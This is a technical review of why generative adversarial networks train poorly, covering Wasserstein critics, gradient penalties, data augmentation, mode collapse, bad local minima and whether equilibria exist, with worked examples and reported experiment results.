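The problem already appears with a single parameter, in an example from *Wasserstein GAN*. The real data are the points $(0,Z)$, with $Z$ spread evenly over $[0,1]$, so they form a vertical line segment. The generator outputs $(\theta,Z)$, a parallel segment at distance $|\theta|$. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}=\begin{cases}\log 2 & \theta\neq 0\\ 0 & \theta=0\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W=|\theta|,$$

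where $W$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Sliding every point straight across moves the mass an average distance of $|\theta|$, and no plan is cheaper because all the mass has to cross the gap.

Suppose the data lie on one line and the generator's samples lie on a parallel line, offset by $\theta$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is 0.69 at both $\theta=1$ and $\theta=0.01$. It stays at that value until $\theta=0$, where it drops to zero, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the solution and gradient descent never moves the generator. The Wasserstein distance has a slope of 1 or −1 on either side of the solution, so gradient descent moves the generator towards the data.

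Instance noise, which damps the rotation in the Dirac-GAN, also gives the generator a usable gradient here. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed it because it makes the distributions overlap, so the divergence between them changes smoothly as the surfaces approach each other. The generator's updates must use noisy samples too, or it can exploit the discriminator's errors on the generator's thin surface, which training does not penalise. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a review, warns that training becomes highly sensitive to the kind of noise.

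### Why the alternative loss is noisy

The generator's usual alternative loss, $-\log D(G(z))$, avoids the vanishing gradient. If $D=1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the discriminator's raw score, the derivative of the original loss, $\log(1-D)$, with respect to $s$ is $-D$, while that of $-\log D$ is $-(1-D)$. For a generated sample with $D=0.001$, the original loss multiplies the gradient of $s$ by $-0.001$, and the alternative multiplies it by $-0.999$.

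The generator now receives the slope of the raw score at almost full strength, but that slope may be mostly error. Arjovsky and Bottou model the errors in a nearly perfect discriminator's value and slope as independent Gaussian noise. Each update is then a ratio of two Gaussians, which follows a Cauchy distribution. This distribution has such heavy tails that its variance is not finite, and averaging over a larger batch does not narrow it. This noise model is crude, since it lets $D$ fall below zero, and they concede that the independence assumption is too strong.

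They therefore also measured the gradients, using the same frozen generators. As the new discriminator improved, the gradient of the alternative loss grew rapidly and became noisier, except when the generator had already converged. Updates along these gradients noticeably lowered the quality of the pictures.

Even without noise, the alternative loss does not minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence. When the two distributions have overlapping densities and the discriminator is optimal, its gradient equals that of

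$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q).$$

The second term has the wrong sign and pushes the distributions apart.

### The Wasserstein critic

Computing the Wasserstein distance directly means searching over every way of moving one distribution onto the other. The Wasserstein GAN uses an equivalent form, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein dual:

$$W(p,q)=\max_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)].$$

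The condition $\|f\|_L\le 1$ means that $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, so the scores of two points never differ by more than the distance between them. If a plan moves mass from $y$ to $x$, then $f(x)-f(y)$ is at most the distance moved, so the difference in average scores can't exceed the average distance the plan moves mass. By the theorem, the best $f$ achieves equality for the plan that minimises this average distance. For the parallel lines with $\theta>0$, the best critic is $f(x_1,x_2)=-x_1$. Real points score 0, generated points score $-\theta$, and the difference is $\theta$.

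This critic has slope 1 at the generated points, where a perfect discriminator would be flat, so more training should give the generator a better gradient. When Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on two Gaussians, the discriminator soon separated them and levelled off, whereas the critic settled on a nearly straight line. They also tested a convolutional generator that lacked batch normalisation, which rescales activations, and used the same number of filters in every layer. The standard GAN failed to learn, but the Wasserstein GAN still produced images. Its training sometimes became unstable with high learning rates or when the critic's optimiser used momentum. Training can also circle the solution instead of converging if the critic takes a fixed number of steps per generator update.

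### Keeping the slope bounded

Without the slope limit, the critic could raise its objective indefinitely by multiplying all its scores by a larger number. A limit of $K$ instead of 1 only multiplies the measured distance by $K$, so training can work without knowing the limit's value, as long as there is a limit.

*Wasserstein GAN* used weight clipping, which forces every weight back into the range −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. Clipping limits how steeply the critic's output can change, but the limit depends heavily on the network's shape. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and every weight at 0.01, can stretch a vector by a factor of 5.12, while a layer with one input and one output shrinks it a hundredfold. A wide clipping range slows the critic's training because the weights take a long time to reach their bounds, and a narrow one can make gradients vanish in a deep network. Arjovsky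 and colleagues called clipping a "clearly terrible" method but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough.

WGAN-GP, from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), replaces clipping with a penalty in the critic's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big],$$

usually with $\lambda=10$. Each point $\hat x$ lies at a random position on the line between a real sample and a generated one. The penalty is centred on 1 because an optimal critic has slope 1 along the paths that the mass travels, as $-x_1$ does between the parallel lines. It is only a soft limit, though. The critic can exceed it at a price, and the penalty checks only the sampled points.

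Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds the limit into the network. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. The normalised layers can't increase distances, and neither can common activation functions such as the rectifier, so the whole network has slope at most 1. The actual slope may be much lower, because one layer may shrink the vectors that the previous layer left at full length.

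### Do critics measure the distance?

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested how well a WGAN-GP critic estimates the Wasserstein distance. They computed the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which was 41.21, then trained a critic for 300,000 steps on batches of 64. After they corrected for the critic's slope, its estimate was about a tenth of the true value across a range of settings. In real training, the critic typically gets at most ten steps between generator updates.

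However, both sets came from CIFAR-10. If they were drawn at random, most of the 41.21 comes from differences between the particular images in each set, and a small estimate from a critic that ignored those differences would be correct. A second test avoids this problem by using eight Gaussians in the plane, where 1,000 samples are enough to measure the distance accurately. In that test, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the critic's estimate.

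More accurate distance estimates did not produce better pictures when Stanczuk and colleagues compared two methods on photographs of celebrity faces. WGAN-GP produced realistic faces even though it measured the distance between two batches badly, while a method that measured it very accurately produced blurry ones. The WGAN-GP loss also did not fall as its faces improved, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues had published curves for bedroom images and a clipped critic in which the loss fell as the images improved.

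One reason is that the distance between two batches poorly estimates the distance between the distributions they were drawn from. In $d$ dimensions, the error shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ samples. At $d=20$, roughly the estimated intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 and celebrity-face images, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated from a 20-dimensional Gaussian that an error of 0.1 would require over $10^{20}$ samples.

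The error also favours the wrong generator. Two independent draws from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian are typically about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, but each is only about $\sqrt d$ from the mean. In high dimensions, even the best pairing of two batches leaves samples farther from each other than from the mean, so a generator that always outputs the mean scores better than a perfect one. With the faces, too, a batch of copies of the average face was closer to real batches than other real faces were.

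A variant of the Wasserstein distance that needs far fewer samples still produced blurry faces. Stanczuk and colleagues therefore also blame the distance's pixel-by-pixel comparison, by which two pictures of the same face are very different if the lighting changes. They conclude that Wasserstein GANs succeed because they approximate the distance poorly.

This conclusion disputes a stronger claim than the one *Wasserstein GAN* made. The paper described the loss as an estimate of the Wasserstein distance up to a scaling factor, and warned that nobody knows how close the estimate is when the critic is finite. The generator also needs only a useful direction from the critic, and the critic can provide one even if it gets the distance wrong. The objection does undermine the explanation that the method works because it minimises the Wasserstein distance.

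The slope limit is a more plausible explanation. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a discriminator built to have slope at most 1 also improved the standard GAN on a low-dimensional task, even though the limit has no connection with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) reported that gradient penalties help equally outside the setting that motivated them. It also found that GANs can learn distributions in cases where they should fail according to the divergence argument. The vanishing-gradient theorem applies to a nearly perfect discriminator. Ordinary training updates the discriminator one or a few steps at a time, and can supply useful gradients before the discriminator becomes that accurate.

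### Memorising a small data set

With little data, a discriminator can also become too confident by memorising the training images. Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained BigGAN, a large image GAN, on 10 or 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 (5,000 or 10,000 images) in *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020). The discriminator's accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent on the training images and fell below 30 per cent on validation images. With 10 per cent of the data, FID began to worsen soon after training started, and the model then collapsed. Even with the full data set, the gap between training and validation accuracy kept growing. *StudioGAN* (2022) describes an earlier finding by Brock and colleagues that discriminators tend to memorise the training set and score images regardless of how realistic they are.

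*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) traced how this affects the generator. They trained StyleGAN2, another leading image GAN, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces. All runs began alike, but FID eventually stopped improving and began to rise, which happened sooner with less data. The rise began when the discriminator's scores for real and generated images no longer overlapped enough. The discriminator increasingly scored held-out real faces like generated ones. Its gradients came to depend on only a handful of features, which left the generator free to produce nonsense elsewhere in the picture.

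A slope limit, such as the spectral normalisation BigGAN already uses, does not prevent overfitting. Some critic with slope at most 1 separates the average scores of those two sets of CIFAR-10 images by 41.21, the exact distance between them. Images are so far apart that even a gently sloping function can give each one its own score. In experiments by Karras and colleagues, a smaller discriminator did not prevent overfitting either, and generally made the results worse.

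Augmentation works better. It applies random changes, such as shifts, colour changes and blanked-out squares, so that the discriminator rarely sees the same picture twice. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of using it with BigGAN on all of CIFAR-10:

| Images that receive random changes | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, in discriminator updates only | 126.96 |
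| Real and generated images, in both players' updates | 8.59 |

If only the real images are altered, the generator learns to copy the blanked-out squares and odd colours. If real and generated images are both altered, but only in the discriminator's updates, the discriminator classifies altered images with over 90 per cent accuracy but recognises fewer than 10 per cent of unaltered generated ones. The generator trains on those unaltered images, so it fools the discriminator and again has nothing to learn from. Altering the images in both networks' updates fixes this, provided that the alterations are differentiable, so that gradients can pass through them. This reduced StyleGAN2's FID from 62.16 to 25.66 with 1,000 faces, but only from 6.16 to 5.05 with 30,000.

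Karras and colleagues adjust the strength of augmentation during training. They track the average sign of the discriminator's raw score on real training images, which is near 0 when the discriminator is unsure and 1 when it accepts them all. They apply each augmentation more often when this average is above 0.6 and less often when it is below. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, repeats their finding that overfitting no longer occurred with this method, even on small data sets. But with 2,000 faces, the method was applying augmentations almost all the time by the end of training, and FID had begun to worsen once their probability passed about 0.5. Above about 0.8, some augmentations can leak into the generated images. For example, if the discriminator almost always receives rotated faces, the generator can no longer learn which way up a face should be.

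## Why do generators miss part of the data?

A generator can receive useful gradients and still cover only part of the data. This failure, called mode collapse, "remains the central concern with adversarial training", according to *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026).

A mode is a peak in the data distribution, such as one digit in a collection of handwritten digits. In total collapse, the generator produces practically the same output for every random input. A generator that drops modes produces convincing samples of some digits and none of others. A generator with low variety within modes produces every digit, but each in nearly the same handwriting. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes total collapse as rare and partial collapse, such as several pictures of the same dog from different angles, as common.

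Dropped modes are easy to overlook. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) points out that dropping modes generally makes samples look better, because the common modes that remain are more typical and the generator can devote its whole capacity to them. Researchers therefore often test on a ring of eight narrow Gaussians, where they can count the modes. *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses* (2023) trained each setting with 200 seeds and counted a Gaussian as covered if at least one generated sample fell within three standard deviations of its centre. This count detects dropped modes but not lost variety within a mode, so a generator that produced only one point near each centre would still score eight out of eight.

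### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

When the discriminator is fixed, the generator affects only one term of the 2014 objective, $\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$, which is an average over inputs $z$. Each input contributes separately, so the generator minimises this term by sending every input to the single point where $D$ is highest, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves.

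Suppose half the data lie at a point $a$ and half at $b$, and the discriminator currently outputs 0.6 at $a$ and 0.5 at $b$. A generator that splits its output evenly has a loss of $-0.80$, while one that sends everything to $a$ has a lower loss, $\log 0.4=-0.92$. The best discriminator against that second generator outputs $1/3$ at $a$, where generated samples are twice as dense as real ones, and 1 at $b$, where all samples are real. The generator then minimises its loss by moving everything to $b$.

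Whether the generator misses part of the data depends on the order of optimisation. In $\min_G\max_D V$, the discriminator responds to each generator, and the solution is $q=p$. In $\max_D\min_G V$, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator by putting all its samples at a single point. Gradient descent-ascent does not clearly favour either order, but the tutorial reports that it often behaves like the second. The tutorial also rejects a common explanation, that the Jensen-Shannon divergence causes the collapse, because GANs that approximately minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ collapse too, even though this divergence heavily penalises missing data.

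Metz and colleagues showed this behaviour on the ring of Gaussians. With standard training, the generator put significant probability on only one Gaussian at a time and moved round the ring without ever settling. Their remedy, unrolling, lets the generator's gradient take account of how the discriminator would respond. Before each generator update, they simulate $K$ discriminator steps, which lead from $\varphi$ to $\varphi_K$, and differentiate through them:

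$$\frac{dV(\theta,\varphi_K)}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial V}{\partial\varphi_K}\,\frac{d\varphi_K}{d\theta}.$$

The second term measures how the simulated discriminator changes when the generator changes. If the generator concentrates its output on one point, the simulated discriminator lowers its score there, which raises the generator's loss. Taking $K$ ordinary discriminator steps before a generator step would supply only the first term. With 10 unrolled steps, the generator quickly spread its output over all eight Gaussians and converged.

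When the discriminator is optimal, $\partial V/\partial\varphi_K$ is zero, so the second term disappears and the ordinary gradient equals the gradient of the true min-max objective. The single-point response is therefore a problem mainly when the discriminator lags behind the generator.

### Forgetting

One reason for the lag is that each discriminator update uses the generator's current samples but not its earlier ones. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2018), in *On catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*, compare the effect to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at earlier ones. Here the earlier tasks are telling the generator's past outputs from real data.

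In one experiment, small networks were trained on a ring of eight Gaussians, with batches large enough to contain real samples from every one. The discriminator gave higher scores to points farther from the current generated samples, whether or not any real data lay there. Some empty regions scored higher than distant real samples. The generator could therefore return to an output that the discriminator had once rejected. The generated samples circled the ring many times, and at step 10,500 both networks were very similar to their state 3,000 steps earlier.

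Thanh-Tung and colleagues found that momentum, which averages gradients over past steps, made the discriminator's slopes steadier. The generator remained collapsed, however, because its samples were still close together and all moved towards the same real point. A WGAN-GP-style gradient penalty spread the samples out by pulling them towards different real points. But the penalty pairs each sample with a new random real point at every step, so the sample keeps changing direction and may never settle.

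### What if the discriminator never lags?

Li, Madry and colleagues (*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, 2018) built a GAN simple enough that they could compute the best discriminator exactly. The data come from an equal mixture of two Gaussians on a line, both with variance 1. The generator is a mixture of the same kind, and training adjusts only its two means. The discriminator outputs 1 inside two intervals and 0 elsewhere.

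The discriminator needs at most two intervals because the difference between the real density $p$ and the generated density $q$ changes sign at most three times, so $p$ exceeds $q$ on at most two intervals. The best discriminator covers exactly the region where $p$ exceeds $q$. Against this discriminator, the generator minimises the total variation distance, which is half the area between the two density curves.

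Li and colleagues proved that training converges from practically any start if the discriminator is set to its optimum before every small generator step, provided that the data's two means are some distance apart and the generator's two starting means are too. If the starting means coincide, they receive identical gradients and can never separate.

Li and colleagues placed the true means at $-0.5$ and $0.5$, tried starting means on a grid from $-1$ to $1$, and ran each start with 120 random discriminators for 3,000 steps. The optimal discriminator always succeeded unless the starting means were equal. Ordinary gradient steps often failed, and so did unrolling with five steps, although less often.

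The cause was a failure called discriminator collapse. The objective's slope with respect to an interval's right end $r$ is $p(r)-q(r)$, and the sign is reversed for the left end. If an interval lies wholly where $q$ exceeds $p$, the right end moves left and the left end moves right until they meet. The interval then gives the generator no gradient and never reopens. Extra discriminator steps only close the interval sooner.

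The two Gaussian mixtures overlap everywhere, so these failures can't be caused by data lying on thin surfaces. However, the discriminators in this example use intervals instead of neural networks, and Li and colleagues leave open how discriminator collapse appears in more general settings.

### Bad basins in the standard loss

A generator can collapse even when the discriminator is optimal, because collapsed outputs can be local minima of the loss. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) found this by studying the loss on a finite set of samples. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) had already suggested, without proof, that bad local equilibria cause collapse.

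The 2014 theory doesn't have this problem because it treats the generator's density $q$ as directly adjustable. The objective is convex in $q$, and probability can disappear from one region and reappear in another. A real generator has to move its samples through the space between those regions.

Take two data points, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two generated samples, $y_1$ and $y_2$. With the best unrestricted discriminator, the standard loss is

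$$L=\max_D\;\tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big[\log D(x_i)+\log(1-D(y_i))\big].$$

If both generated samples are on $x_1$, that point holds one real and two generated samples. The discriminator's best score there is $D=1/3$, which contributes $\log\tfrac13+2\log\tfrac23=-1.91$. At $x_2$, which has no generated samples, the best score is 1, which contributes 0, so $L=-1.91/4=-0.477$.

To match the data, one generated sample must move to $x_2$. As soon as it leaves $x_1$, the discriminator can score it 0. One real and one generated sample remain at $x_1$, and $L$ rises to $2\log\tfrac12/4=-0.347$. $L$ falls to $-0.693$ only when the moving sample reaches $x_2$. Every small move from the collapsed position raises the loss, so that position is a strict local minimum.

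The relativistic pairing loss removes this barrier by comparing each generated sample with a real one:

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\max_f\;\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{f(y_i)-f(x_i)}},$$

where $f$ is a raw score. If both samples are on $x_1$, then $y_1$ and $x_1$ have the same score whatever $f$ is, so the first pair contributes $\log\tfrac12$. The discriminator can score $x_2$ far above $y_2$, so the second pair contributes 0 and the loss is $-0.347$. When $y_2$ leaves $x_1$, neither term changes. It can travel to $x_2$ without raising the loss.

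| Generated samples | Standard loss | Pairing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both away from the data | 0 | 0 |
| $y_1$ on $x_1$, $y_2$ away from the data | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Both on $x_1$ | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| $y_1$ on $x_1$, $y_2$ on $x_2$ | −0.693 | −0.693 |

For $n$ data points and $n$ samples, Sun and colleagues proved that the standard loss has $n^n-n!$ bad local minima. In each one, every sample is on a data point, but at least two samples share a point, so another point has none. There are 2 such minima for two points, 21 for three and almost 10 billion for ten. The same holds for two other common losses, hinge and least squares. With the pairing loss, every arrangement has a path to the best one along which the loss never increases.

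*The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) had introduced the pairing loss for a different reason. Half of each training batch is fake, so if the generated samples start to look more realistic, the discriminator should become less confident in the real ones. A score that depends on the difference between a real and a generated sample accounts for this, unlike the standard loss.

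Sun and colleagues then trained four-layer networks on two clusters, at 0 and 4. With the standard loss, the generated samples stayed near 0 for long periods. The discriminator's loss dropped to about 0.48, which matches the collapsed value in the table apart from the sign. At step 2,800, the discriminator's output was about $1/3$ at 0 and 1 at 4, as the calculation predicts. With the pairing loss, the samples escaped after 800 steps, about three times faster than with the standard loss.

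On CIFAR-10 images, the pairing loss improved FID from 49.13 to 33.79 without spectral normalisation, but only from 28.07 to 27.16 with it. Sun and colleagues suspect that spectral normalisation already smooths the loss landscape. The two-cluster experiment is clearer evidence about collapse than these FID scores.

Gradient descent may not find a downhill path even when one exists, and the theorem's results apply to networks only if the networks are flexible enough. The best arrangement in this analysis is an exact copy of the training set, so the theorem does not show whether a generator produces anything new.

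### Where these explanations compete

Li and colleagues' result suggests that a better discriminator would prevent collapse, but Sun and colleagues' result suggests otherwise. The results differ because they concern different kinds of data. A Gaussian has some density everywhere, so even a slight shift in one mean changes the fit at a distant mode. When the data are isolated points, moving a sample towards a point doesn't improve the fit until the sample lands on it. Image collections are closer to isolated points when they contain few images relative to the number of dimensions, and Sun and colleagues expect the bad basins to matter most there.

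The single-point reply and the bad basins also lead to different behaviour. In the two-cluster experiment, if the generator could make its best reply, all its samples would jump to 4, where the discriminator's output is 1. Instead they stay near 0, because the local gradient does not lead them towards 4. A generator that moves from mode to mode therefore suggests a discriminator that lags or forgets, while one that stays in the same place suggests a basin. Both can occur in one run, since training can circle near a bad minimum as easily as near a good one.

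Instability and missing modes also need separate remedies. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved that without a gradient penalty, the pairing loss does not always converge. With the same R1 and R2 penalties, training was stable with either loss, but the standard loss still missed about 300 of 1,000 modes, while the pairing loss missed none.

### Discriminators too small to detect the loss

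A finite discriminator can't detect every gap in the generator's output. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, calculated how many different images are enough to fool every discriminator of a given size. For a discriminator with $k$ parameters, a stock of about

$$m\approx\frac{k\log(k/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

images, up to constants, is enough to keep its advantage below $\varepsilon$.

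The proof uses $m$ images drawn at random from the real distribution. For any single discriminator, the average score on these images is probably close to the average over all real images, and the chance of an error above $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-m\varepsilon^2}$. A discriminator with $k$ parameters can represent only about $e^{k\log(k/\varepsilon)}$ noticeably different functions, so once $m\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $k\log(k/\varepsilon)$, the error is probably small for all of them at once. A generator that produces only these $m$ images then gets nearly the same average score as the real data from every discriminator of that size. More training data does not help, because the required $m$ depends on the discriminator's size.

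The theorem shows that such a generator exists, but not that training finds it. The stock of images can also be very large. With a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 100 million images before the logarithmic factor, which few people would call a collapse. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) adds that many classes of network can in principle distinguish any two different distributions. The two results are compatible because a measured difference can be above zero but too small to guide training.

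### Counting faces with the birthday paradox

Whether real GANs have such small stocks is an empirical question. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, answered it with a test based on the birthday paradox: among only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. If a generator has $N$ equally likely images, a batch of about $\sqrt N$ is likely to contain a duplicate. The test has four steps:

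1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and judge whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If duplicates turn up about half the time, the generator has roughly $s^2$ different images.

A standard convolutional GAN trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, produced a duplicate in at least half of its batches of about 400 faces. Squaring the batch size suggests that it can generate about 160,000 different faces. (The exact formula for equally likely images gives about 115,000.) A GAN with an added encoder, which maps images back to inputs, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests about a million faces. That is five times the size of the training set but still far below the variety of human faces.

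One test on CIFAR-10 used a GAN that generates each class separately. Batches of 500 images were needed to find duplicate aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships, but batches of 50 were enough for cars or frogs, which suggests that the GAN produces only about 2,500 different images each of cars and frogs. The duplicates looked quite different from the nearest training images, so the generator was not simply copying the data.

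The test can mislead if one image is much more common than the rest. A generator that produces one image 10 per cent of the time would probably repeat it within about 20 samples, however varied its other output. Arora and Zhang reply that producing one image so often would also be a failure. The test also needs sharp images, so they could not apply it reliably to the blurry output of variational autoencoders.

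They tested the capacity argument more directly by varying only the discriminator's width. The estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. They call this a crude first test, and a larger discriminator may help for other reasons. Forgetting can make a lack of capacity worse. Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that the discriminator uses most of its capacity near the current generated samples, which leaves less for the rest of the data.

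### Low variety within modes

A GAN can train stably and still produce too little variety within each mode. In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) trained small GANs on points spread evenly around a circle. They measured recall, the share of real points that fall within a neighbourhood around a generated sample, and coverage, the share of real points that have a generated sample close by. A few scattered samples can inflate recall more easily than coverage, because the usual method of measuring recall draws a larger neighbourhood around an isolated sample.

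| Training on the circle | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 0.754 | 0.336 |
| With R1 | 0.948 | 0.372 |
| With pairing regularisation | 0.962 | 0.851 |
| With both | 0.944 | 0.841 |

With R1, the generator could produce points on almost all of the circle, but most samples still fell in narrow arcs. Lin and colleagues call this many-to-one collapse, because many different inputs produce nearly the same output. A circle has no separate modes, so one could also describe the sparse arcs as partly dropped data. Judging by their sample plots, the relativistic loss did not solve the problem either.

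Thanh-Tung and colleagues proposed one way a generator could lose variety. A layer with weight matrix $W$ gives two activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ nearly the same output if $W(a_1-a_2)\approx0$. This happens for more pairs when $W$ has low rank, meaning its output varies in few independent directions. They argue that training tends to make the columns of a fully connected layer more alike, which lowers the layer's rank, whereas convolutional layers nearly always keep full rank. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) found a similar link in a different kind of generator, where collapsed models had weights of lower rank.

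Pairing regularisation acts on the generator directly. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the relativistic pairing loss: it pairs each generated sample with the input that produced it. An extra network computes a similarity $s_{ij}$ between output $G(z_i)$ and input $z_j$, and the generator's loss gains a term proportional to

$$-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

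where $B$ is the batch size and $\tau$ a constant. The term is small when the extra network can tell which input produced each output, and large when different inputs produce outputs that look alike. Unlike the discriminator, the extra network works with the generator, and training adjusts both to lower the same term.

Pairing regularisation complements the R1 gradient penalty rather than replacing it. On a mixture of Gaussians, coverage was 0.283 with R1 alone, 0.483 with pairing regularisation alone, and 0.861 with both. Pairing regularisation alone left one Gaussian uncovered.

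On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, pairing regularisation raised StyleGAN2's coverage from 0.637 to 0.731, averaged over three seeds, and left recall almost unchanged. A rival method that pushes outputs apart scored 0.46. With adaptive augmentation, coverage was 0.780 without pairing regularisation and 0.784 with it. Lin and colleagues think that augmentation hides the many-to-one problem without solving it. But augmentation alone raised coverage more than pairing regularisation did, so for images, the extra network that pairing regularisation needs adds little once augmentation is used.

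## Can better losses and algorithms make adversarial training reliable?

None of the repairs described so far is guaranteed to work for real networks. The stronger theorems cover only convex-concave games, and the local ones assume that training starts close to a good equilibrium. Theorists have since shown that algorithms can guarantee very little more for smooth games in general. Meanwhile, practitioners have combined a few well-understood losses and penalties into a recipe that trains well on several image datasets.

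### Why convex-concave games are solvable

In a convex-concave game, every gradient gives reliable information about where the solution $(x^*,y^*)$ lies. Suppose the players are at $(x,y)$. A convex function never falls below its tangents and a concave one never rises above them, so

$$\nabla_x f\cdot(x-x^*)\ge f(x,y)-f(x^*,y),\qquad \nabla_y f\cdot(y^*-y)\ge f(x,y^*)-f(x,y).$$

Adding the two gives

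$$\nabla_x f\cdot(x-x^*)+\nabla_y f\cdot(y^*-y)\;\ge\; f(x,y^*)-f(x^*,y)\;\ge\; 0,$$

where the last step holds because neither player gains by leaving the equilibrium. The left-hand side is positive when a joint gradient step points towards the solution, so the step never points away from it. On the game $xy$ the left-hand side is exactly zero. The step is then at right angles to the solution, which is why the players circle, and a small correction such as extragradient's is enough to bring them in.

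Each gradient also rules out every candidate on the wrong side of a plane through the current point. A cut through the centre of gravity of the remaining candidates removes at least 37 per cent of them, so the search region shrinks geometrically. The number of gradient evaluations needed to solve the game to accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore grows only polynomially in the number of variables $d$ and in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) note in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*. None of this applies to a GAN, because its objective is neither convex in the generator's weights nor concave in the discriminator's.

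### A GAN may have no equilibrium

If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, an equilibrium exists in which it does so and the discriminator gives every sample the same score. The generator can't gain because all outputs score alike, and the discriminator can't gain because the two distributions are identical. But common forms of regularisation prevent a generator from reproducing its training set, and a generator that did so would only have memorised the data. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) therefore studies generators that cannot match the data.

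Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs $wz+u$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian input and regularisation keeps $|w|\le1$, so its output is always too narrow. The sensible choice is $w=1$ and $u=0$. The density ratio is then

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\tfrac12\,e^{3x^2/8},$$

and the optimal discriminator, $p/(p+q)$, outputs 0.33 at $x=0$ and 0.69 at $x=2$. Because the data are wider than the output, a sample scores higher the farther it is from the centre. Against this fixed discriminator, the generator lowers its loss by shifting all its output to the left or the right. The sensible value $u=0$ is the worst it could choose.

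The same argument rules out every other generator of this form. In an equilibrium, the discriminator must be optimal for the generator, so we only need to check each generator against its own optimal discriminator. The generator's loss is then the average of $-\log(1+p/q)$ over its output. For any nonzero $w$ in the permitted range, $\log(p/q)$ is an upward-curving parabola, which makes the loss strictly concave in $u$. A strictly concave function of an unrestricted variable has no minimum, so the generator can always lower its loss.

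Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this for the original GAN in any dimension, provided that the input and the data have the same number of dimensions. They also prove related results for two Wasserstein versions. However, the Wasserstein versions do have an equilibrium when the mismatch comes from regularisation making the output too wide instead of too narrow.

They also trained three GANs (a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping, WGAN-GP and a GAN with spectral normalisation) on handwritten digits and celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen. It fell quickly for all six combinations of GAN and dataset, and the pictures lost their quality completely. Training had therefore not reached an equilibrium, although the test doesn't show whether one existed for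 these networks.

### Letting the discriminator reply

An equilibrium may be the wrong target because it ignores the order of play in the min-max formula. The generator chooses first and the discriminator replies, but an equilibrium requires the generator's choice to be optimal against a fixed discriminator. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proposed a weaker notion, the local min-max point, which accounts for this order. At such a point, the discriminator is at a local maximum, and the generator is at a local minimum of the value that results from the discriminator's best nearby reply.

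Suppose $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises $f(x,y)=-x^2+4xy-2y^2$. If $y$ stays at 0, the function is $-x^2$, so $x$ can lower it by moving in either direction, and the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. If $y$ can respond to $x$, its best choice is $y=x$, which turns the function into $x^2$. This has its minimum at 0, so the origin is a local min-max point. The Jacobian of descent-ascent there has eigenvalues $-1\pm2.65i$, whose real parts are negative, so the method converges to the origin from nearby if the steps are small. Freezing $y$ at 0 and continuing to train $x$ would make the loss fall without limit, much as in the experiment with frozen discriminators.

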